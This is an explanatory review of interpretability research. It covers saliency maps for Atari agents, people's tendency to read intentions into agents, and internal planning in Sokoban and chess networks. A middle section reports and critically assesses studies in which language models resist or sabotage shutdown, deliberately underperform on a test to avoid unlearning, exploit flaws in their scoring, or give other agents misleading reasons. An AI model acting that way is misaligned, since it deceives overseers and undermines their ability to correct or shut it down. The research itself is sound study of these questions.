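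### Making a saliency map

The gradient method, also called Jacobian saliency, calculates how sensitive the network's outputs are to a small change in each pixel. These outputs are usually logits, the raw scores the network turns into action probabilities. The perturbation method blurs or covers a small patch, runs the network on the altered picture and records how far the outputs move, then repeats this across the picture. A variant called object saliency paints out a whole object, such as an enemy, in the background colour.

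The van example shows why a network's sensitivity to an input is not its reason for a decision. Suppose the van's network takes a parcel when the score fee − 2 × weight is positive. The gradient of this score is 1 for the fee and −2 for the weight for every parcel. Parcels the van takes and parcels it leaves therefore have the same map, so the map cannot explain why the van treated them differently.

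A perturbation map varies from parcel to parcel, but it also depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the input. If the researcher replaces the fee with the average of 20 euros, the score of a 10 kg parcel at 30 euros falls from 10 to 0, and the fee looks important. If the parcel's fee is already 20 euros, the score stays the same and the fee looks irrelevant, although the network used it in the same way. Similarly, blurring a patch of plain background doesn't change the picture, so the patch looks irrelevant even if the policy depends on it being empty.

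The altered pictures are also a problem because a game never draws a half-blurred ball, so a network's response to one may be a poor guide to how it plays. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) make this point in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, then examine how far researchers' claims had gone beyond what their saliency maps could support.

### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equate the bright areas with the agent's focus. Forty (87%) also suggest what the policy has learned. Only three of the 46 (7%) come with further evidence. A single paper contributed 17 of the claims, so the percentages partly reflect how that paper used saliency maps. Testing was also uncommon when counted by paper, since only two of the 11 tested any of their claims.

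In Ms Pacman, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside one of them, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned the enemy formation upside down, and the agent went on shooting from the left and failed to clear it. In Seaquest, a different team suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. All three results agreed with the original claims, so the survey shows that researchers seldom checked their claims but doesn't show how often the claims were wrong.

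Some of the claims would be hard to check as they stand. One paper reports that in a racing game "the agent celebrates in advance". Another describes a diver in Seaquest as noticed by the agent but "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues doubt that anyone could refute a claim about misunderstanding. I think this one can be made testable by putting an enemy exactly where the diver was and comparing how often the agent shoots. But that would only test whether the policy follows the same rule for both, not what the agent understands.

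Researchers can explain similar behaviour very differently, even within one paper. Nikulin and colleagues (2019) studied two versions of a Breakout agent, both of which dug a tunnel through the wall of bricks. One version's saliency map was bright at the end of the tunnel, and they suggested that this agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. The other's map was bright over the upper part of the screen, and they speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and just aimed wherever it had already hit bricks.

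To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

*{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.*

The template separates three claims that a phrase like "the agent aims at the tunnel" combines. Each can be false independently of the others, and a saliency map is direct evidence only for the first.

### Three tests on game state

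Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form on agents they had trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. They used ToyBox, which provides versions of several Atari games in which researchers can set the positions of objects directly. The game then draws the changed state itself, so the network sees a normal screen. Ideally the change also preserves the concept being tested, as when a mirrored wall still contains a tunnel. They contrast this with a "fat-hand" intervention, which accidentally changes something else that matters.

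In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it, and digging one is among the best-known examples of apparent strategy in a trained network. The saliency map was bright over the tunnel, which led to the hypothesis that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and direct the ball towards it.

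If agents learn to aim at tunnels, the bright area of the saliency map should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency at the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the left, but the original pattern still did not return. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the claim "agents learn to aim at tunnels" does not hold for all possible tunnels.

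The result undermines the map as evidence for the claim, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the test measured saliency and not where the ball went. The agent might send the ball into a tunnel on the left just as reliably, with less saliency there. Or it might aim only at tunnels where it usually digs them, much as the CoinRun agents went to where the coin had always been. Counting how often the ball enters a tunnel in each position would distinguish these possibilities.

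Amidar resembles Pac-Man, with a player who has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could in principle use the score to track how far it is along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at the same intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

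All four changes affected the rewards the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to the original pattern. The correlation between the change in object saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, whereas the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. They are weak either way.)

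The map correctly indicated that the policy was sensitive to the score, since changing the score did harm the agent's play. But it could not show how much harm a particular change would cause, or why. An agent that navigates by the score would play worse after these changes, but so might one that is disrupted by numbers it has never seen at that point in the game.

People watching saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar had the impression that enemies grew more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the enemies' distance from the player and their saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. If the impression was right, the correlations between distance and saliency should be clearly negative.

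| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 (probably −0.030) | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The correlation printed for enemy 2, −0.298, is probably a misprint. Over 1,000 frames it would be highly significant, but the p-value beside it is 0.35, which fits a correlation of −0.030.

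In ordinary play, enemy 4's saliency rose somewhat as it came closer, with a tiny p-value, so Atrey and colleagues overstate their result when they say there is no correlation. But the relationship disappeared when they moved the enemy themselves. The p-values imply roughly 130 measurements for that enemy after the moves, enough to rule out a correlation as strong as −0.275. The rise in ordinary play was presumably caused by something else that tends to happen when enemy 4 is near. The experiment did not measure avoidance, so it does not show that the agent fails to avoid enemies.

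The three studies cover two games and one training method, so they cannot establish how often saliency maps mislead. They support the paper's recommendation to use the maps to find hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. In Anderson and colleagues' user study, saliency maps only marginally improved people's descriptions of an agent, which is consistent with this limited role.

### What people infer from watching an agent learn

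The supposed link between nearby enemies and saliency came from people looking for a pattern that made sense to them. Observers do something similar when they see only the agent's movements. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe what was happening while they watched recordings of agents in training.

In the first of two studies, nine people watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The program used the simplest form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one score for each action on each square. On the smaller grid of 4 by 4 squares, the table held 64 scores. Except when exploring at random, the program chose each move by comparing the four scores for its current square.

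Observers described much more than a table lookup. One remarked that "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it", which describes a table fairly well. But another said that the agent had realised it could not use the first two rows and was thinking about whether it could use the third, and nothing in a table lookup corresponds to that thinking. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the comments into four themes: goals (23 comments), knowledge (36), decision making (50) and how the agent learned (18). They write that the comments on decision making may hint at an "over-attribution of deliberate strategy".

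They also give an example of a mistaken goal, in which an observer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. The observer was partly right, because falling into a hole ends the run with no reward, so training favours a policy that avoids holes. "Safely" may describe the behaviour accurately, but as a claim about the agent's goal it implies that the agent would accept a longer route to reduce a risk even if it gained no reward by doing so. The recordings could not show that.

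The wording of the questions probably encouraged these answers. The researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the figure on the screen looked like a person. For the second study, they replaced the figure with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. The arm learned with a neural network instead of a lookup table. The 34 participants, recruited online, each watched six clips from early, middle and late training and answered four open questions about each clip, which produced 816 responses.

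The same four themes applied to both robots. Comments that the robot lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last clips, and people's estimates of progress followed the robots' real learning curves. People can therefore tell from behaviour that an agent is improving, and roughly how fast. Their accounts of how it improves were less reliable. One person said the robot had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left. Only eight responses explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, even though everyone had just read an introduction to it.

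The second study is a poor measure of how readily people attribute goals, because the researchers described the robot's objectives in the briefing and then asked in the questionnaire what goals it had. Some participants still wrote that the robot was not making decisions at all. The researchers also did not score the comments for accuracy. Adding clips of a robot moving at random would help, because any strategy people saw in those clips would be imagined.

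### The dispute over intentional words

Observers are even more inclined to attribute intentions to language-model agents, because these agents write about plans, wishes and reasons. Some researchers use words such as "deceive", "pretend" and "know" to describe the agents' behaviour, and others object that the experiments do not justify these words. The dispute is sharpest over scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

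*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's long "sentences" were mostly repeated requests for food, consistent with signing more or less at random until the food arrived.

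Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretation. For example, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models could strategically underperform in safety tests, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the cover story. A model that wavers between instructions to finish a task and to shut down looks more menacing than one that wavers between recommending two desserts, even if the conflict has the same form.

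Their objections to particular words vary in strength. They argue that a deceiver must privately hold an accurate view while giving a false one, and that researchers should establish both before using the word "deception". That seems right for any claim about intent. They also object to the statement that models "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the evidence showed only that models could pick out transcripts of evaluations. By that logic, they write, an image classifier that can tell indoor from outdoor scenes would know whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is not quite fair, because a classifier receives no picture of its own surroundings, whereas a language model's own conversation is the kind of text it had learned to classify. Whether the model applies the distinction to its own case still needs a separate test.

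Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for evidence that matches the claim. They distinguish behavioural evidence (what a model does under stated conditions), functional evidence (what effects the behaviour has, for instance on users) and causal-mechanistic evidence (why the behaviour happens). In this report's terms, behavioural evidence supports a description claim, while a claim about intentions needs causal-mechanistic evidence, with interventions and tests of other explanations. They would downgrade any claim about intent that lacks it.

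Even behavioural measurements can be unstable. Some models become harmful in many areas after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, and researchers usually measure this by asking another language model to grade the answers. When Gupta and colleagues regraded the same answers with different graders and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% without such a baseline therefore gives little evidence that there is any misalignment to explain.

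One reply, based on Dennett's view of goals, is that intentional words are justified when they help predict behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the everyday example of a programmer who says that a model is confused because it "thinks" the project uses a different software tool. This explanation suggests a fix, which is to mention the right tool in the prompt. The paper also finds that a model's beliefs are hard to establish when judging whether it has strategically deceived anyone. These findings are compatible, because the programmer can test the attribution in a minute and loses little if it is wrong, while a charge of deception usually concerns a single past action.

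Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend their vocabulary in the same way in *Trilemma*, arguing that attributing a goal to an agent halfway through a run makes the second half much easier to predict. In their simulated office, agents allocated work for employees, two of whom had confided that they wanted to avoid a certain colleague. Of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 135 pursued the employee's wish, and 107 of those gave other agents a false or misleading reason for the choice, although nobody had told them to. Someone who attributed the goal "keep her away from Bob, and keep the reason private" would have predicted most of this behaviour.

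Taraz and colleagues count a statement as deceptive if the agent systematically attempts to make another agent believe something false. The definition leaves out intent but still involves goals, because "systematically" means in a goal-directed way. Leaving out intent is useful in practice because many agents noted in their written reasoning that a claim conflicted with the evidence, then persuaded themselves that it was merely a positive way of putting things. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an intention to deceive would miss much of this.

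Another reply is that exploratory work is needed because nobody can design a controlled experiment on a behaviour nobody has noticed, and a vivid word may help people notice it. Gupta and colleagues accept this as long as authors label the work exploratory. Summerfield and colleagues add that a single case reveals little about a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a record of many calls can show which.

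The most serious reply is that demands for more evidence could delay regulation here, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not change anyone's assessment of the evidence. Gupta and colleagues more explicitly separate assessing the evidence from deciding whether to act, and allow that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and incident reports. A simple calculation supports them. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% can therefore argue for the precaution without claiming that the danger is established.

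### Shutdown resistance as a test case

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to keep working. Self-preservation was an obvious explanation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) tested it against the possibility that the models did not know which instruction took priority.

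They rebuilt the set-up and used it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to fetch a series of maths problems by running a command, then submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that running the command again would shut the machine down. If the model complied with the shutdown, it could not submit its answers. They varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

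| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| The same, with the shutdown instruction given priority over all others | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

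Anything except running the command immediately counted as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early or to save them, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. By the 3/n bound, the true rate of non-compliance in each of the last three versions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in those three versions, over 500 runs each.

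The model's written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning referred to finishing its task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

The last version is especially informative because the instructions are the original ones and the machine still shuts down, but the task no longer gives the model a reason to prevent it. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted here too. The "wiped and replaced" result is less informative. The researchers added that threat only after giving the shutdown instruction priority, when compliance was already at 100%, so a weak preference for survival could easily have gone unnoticed. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive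 test. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference is possible and concludes only that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

A reader commenting on the post objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong diagnosis. The reader argued that the model worked out that being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task, and acted on that reasoning until a clearer instruction outweighed it. A system with almost any goal could reason the same way, the reader added, which is why people worry about shutdown. A member of the research team replied that the experiment is evidence only of avoiding shutdown for the sake of one assigned task, which is different from a general tendency to seek survival.

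The results fit both descriptions, because both predict that the model will resist shutdown when it blocks the task and comply when it doesn't or when the instructions resolve the conflict. The two descriptions predict different behaviour in new cases. Another reader proposed giving the model a goal through training instead of through the prompt, since an instruction might not override a trained goal so easily. That experiment would help determine how worrying the original behaviour was.

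The more cautious explanation is also full of intentional words, such as a "misguided attempt" to complete what the model "perceives as the primary goal". The investigation succeeded because it compared two goals that predicted different behaviour, and avoiding such words would not have made it more rigorous. This case strongly supports Summerfield and colleagues' demand for control conditions, but their warnings about vocabulary matter less here.

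### Testing other apparent motives

Clarifying the instructions also removed most of the evidence in a second case. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), looked at models that deliberately do badly in a test. They told DeepSeek R1 that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, it would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the prompt mentioned finding out whether it could be deployed. Two edited versions of the prompt reduced the share of low-scoring runs to 6.5% and 4.2%, and a similar change reduced it from 31.6% to zero in o3.

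Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour. But their edits, which may have clarified those wishes, also made the document longer and moved the consequences into a section marked as meant for developers, or into a list of past changes. This made the threat less prominent, and a model that cared about deployment might respond to that too. The edits are therefore fat-hand interventions in Atrey and colleagues' sense. The conclusion is weaker still for o3, because OpenAI does not show the model's full reasoning.

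Investigation sometimes supports the apparent motive. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, uses the agents' written reasoning to generate hypotheses and then changes the environment to test them, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps. Across six environments, it finds that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort, and that stronger models exploit flaws in their scoring strategically while weaker ones do not. The paper leaves uncertain whether Kimi believes its shortcuts go against the user's wishes.

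*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tried to measure how strategic such behaviour is in general. It varied 12 features of 11 simulated situations and recorded how often 23 language models did something their operators had not authorised. Six of the features were strategic, such as a conflict between the model's goal and its operators' goals. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, did not affect what the model stood to gain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the experiment took over 600,000 runs, and each group of features explained about half of the changes in behaviour.

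The institute interprets this as partial support for the view that models in these situations act as if they had goals at odds with their users', but warns that a different choice of features could have produced a different split. One of the two most influential strategic features was whether the prompt gave the model an explicit goal. A model that simply follows instructions would also respond to that, so the strategic half probably includes some ordinary obedience. Goal conflict, the other influential feature, is better evidence. It raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 14%.

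Experiments can sometimes support a specific claim about a model's intentions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two families of open-weight models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. In some experiments, the models' behaviour looked deceptive although the proposed deceptive mechanism was absent. In others, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer, as expected if the model took account of whether the answer would mislead. Shkolnikov adds that even a deceptive mechanism does not establish that the model originated the deception, because the objective may have come from elsewhere, such as the prompt.

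## Plans found inside game-playing networks

Observers also readily describe a network that performs well as planning. In chess and in puzzles, researchers can test this description by examining the network's internals, because the rules determine exactly what a future move is and some networks have separate activations for every square of the board.

### Telling a plan from a reflex

A chess network might learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once usually wins one of them, and choose such moves without working out what follows. A network with look-ahead computes the consequences of future moves before it chooses the present one. The claim that a network looks ahead is about how it chooses moves, and strong play is not enough to establish it, because either method can produce good moves.

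Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, call any sequence of future actions a plan. They reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the best, so a network can have a plan without searching.

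Researchers usually begin by training probes to predict a network's future moves from its activations. In a deterministic puzzle, the current position determines the next 50 moves even if the policy only reacts to each position without planning, so a powerful enough probe could compute those moves itself. Researchers therefore compare their probes with probes that receive the raw board or the activations of an untrained network. They also need to intervene on the activations to show that the network uses the decoded information. Even then, the network might have retrieved the whole sequence from memory. To rule this out, researchers have to identify the process that builds and revises the plan.

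### Decoding plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

Both teams studied a recurrent network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training was model-free, meaning it was given no model of the game's rules and no search procedure. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. The layers run three times for each move. The network solves more levels with extra computing time before its first move, which suggests planning. In the 2024 study, six of these extra "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

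Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. The probe for a square received only that square's 32 activations in one layer, so with five possible answers it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, so the network must store the information about a square's future at the square itself.

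The 2024 study used a probe that combined all three layers and tested it on hard levels. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms, was 86% for boxes and 72% for the agent. It correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming, so the figure describes a fairly settled plan.

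To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. In one kind, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. They made 25 levels of each kind and rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without interference, the network takes the short route. Each probe has one direction in activation space for each possible answer. They added the "never" direction at squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction for the first step along it. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

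| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar size diverted the agent about 30% of the time, and the rate varied greatly between directions, so the agent's route must be fairly easy to disturb. The box result for layer 3 is the most convincing, at 81% against 4%. But no box ever leaves a wall square, so the "never" direction may partly represent "wall", and adding it might block the short route instead of editing a plan.

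Taufeeque and colleagues ran their causal test on standard hard levels, with 24,000 data points. They moved the activations h along the probe's weight vector p, only as far as necessary to bring the probe's score h · p up to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

If α is 30, the intervention raises a score of 4 to 30 and leaves a score of 35 unchanged. The box went in the new direction in 49% of cases, and the agent in only 7%. Some of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, so Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked. This more generous measure gave success rates of 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

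When the interventions stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan. This could mean that it keeps re-evaluating its plan. But the interventions changed only one square at a time, so the old plan remained in the activations of the other squares and may have been restored from there.

### How the network builds a plan

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans after each round of computation. Routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once, and some disappeared after hitting an obstacle. They compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. The evidence was mostly pictures until Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the procedure in the weights.

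Researchers inspected all 96 channels of a trained DRC network by hand and found that they could read its plan without a probe. Many single channels represent movement in one direction. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will later go right. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels. To test the labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

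A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new activation from the square and its neighbours. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the kernels between path channels build plans as follows:

1. The input weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. In a "push right" channel, a forward kernel activates the square to the right of an active one, and a backward kernel activates the square to the left. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channels for other directions, which produces turns. Routes therefore tend to go straight for as long as they can.
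3. Walls make the path channels negative. The extension kernels carry the negative values back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.
4. Where channels for two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of an open row and its target is on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the plan starts with squares 1 and 6 active, the first extension adds 2 and 5 and the second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. A chain that grew only from the box would need five extensions.

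Several interventions support this account. In cases from 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. This stopped the erasing in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that represent imminent moves. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Removing the weights through which two directions suppress each other left both routes active.

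The account also explains why the network solves simple zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones. The activation fades as a route gets longer. This suggests a repair, and when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and a different level of 40 by 40. (Their main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but an appendix shows a network with that factor stuck in a loop.) The repair's success is evidence for the account, because a merely convenient description of the weights would probably not have led to a repair that worked.

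It also affects the interpretation of the earlier intervention with the "never" direction. In this network, a wall and a decision not to push a box both appear as low or negative values in the same channels, so the distinction between blocking a route and editing the plan may not be sharp.

Editing the channels for the next action changed the agent's move in 99.7% of cases, but those channels sit just before the output, so this is weak evidence of planning. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and editing through the earlier probe worked in 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53% for the channels and 21% for the probe.

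### Does it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They could not decode a value for each plan, and the thinking time the network needed for a level did not correlate with the work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The 2025 study found rival routes active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them, which is closer to search. But the mechanism compares activation strengths, which are not forecasts of reward.

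Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses between a route of 13 moves and one of 7. When they started it with both routes almost complete and two squares missing from each, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes because they are complete sooner, and it apparently never compares lengths. Someone who saw only its ordinary play, and knew that each step loses 0.1 points, could easily have concluded that it aims for the shortest solution.

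Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network builds and revises plans, but weaker evidence that it has learned a goal, because the "value function" they point to consists of the same activations that represent the plan.

### Pacing in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these circles, which look like dithering, give the network more rounds of computation before a push it cannot undo. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so if later rewards count in full, the circle raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

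On medium-difficulty levels they recorded 13,702 circles, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other runs. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 otherwise. These figures fit the proposal, but a poor plan also has more room to improve, whether or not the agent is circling.

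Interventions are better evidence. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Another test made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more, so the walking itself contributed little. A third test trained new networks that could do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these networks waited instead of walking, while the total time spent in circles stayed about the same.

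The proposal does not cover every case in which the agent moves in circles. The agent also circles after a level has become unsolvable, until time runs out, and Taufeeque and colleagues excluded many of these cases. Some of the remaining circles may be accidental.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also do not explain how or when the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves walking. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

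Similar channels and kernels appear in four more DRC networks that were trained separately, so the procedure is not an accident of one training run. It may still depend on the architecture, in which information spreads between neighbouring squares, so a route can naturally grow one square at a time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of another type and in a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has traced the weights in similar detail in either case.

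### Whether AI agents can rediscover these findings

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues to test AI agents as researchers. (Chung also co-wrote the Sokoban study.) Six language-model agents worked without internet access in Station, an environment where they could run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. They were given a trained network and asked whether agents like it form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour.

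Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33, or 75.8%. They were better at decoding future moves than at working out how plans form or using plans to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Without two features of Station that discourage agents from abandoning a line of research early, the agents recovered 57.9%.

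The language models date from 2026 and the Sokoban paper from 2025, so the models' training data may have included its findings. But the other systems used some of the same models and recovered far less, and an agent reciting the paper would probably have mentioned planning from both ends. The agents also had a substantial hint, since they were told in the question to look for plans. They were less successful at choosing their own questions. One of the Sokoban paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mainly because they concentrated on minor details.

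### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder case because the network is much larger and nobody has found a complete procedure in its weights. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search through continuations, as KataGo does in Go. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

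The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of activations. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which copy information from square to square. For every pair of squares, a number called an attention weight determines how much each head copies.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network would probably get wrong without looking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved and a smaller version could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. They count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

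They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so the change probably affected something deeper than a surface pattern. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. Those effects averaged 0.55, even though picking the largest of 61 favours the other squares.

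They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a 50% probability to 18%. Removing this weight had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must have other routes for the information.

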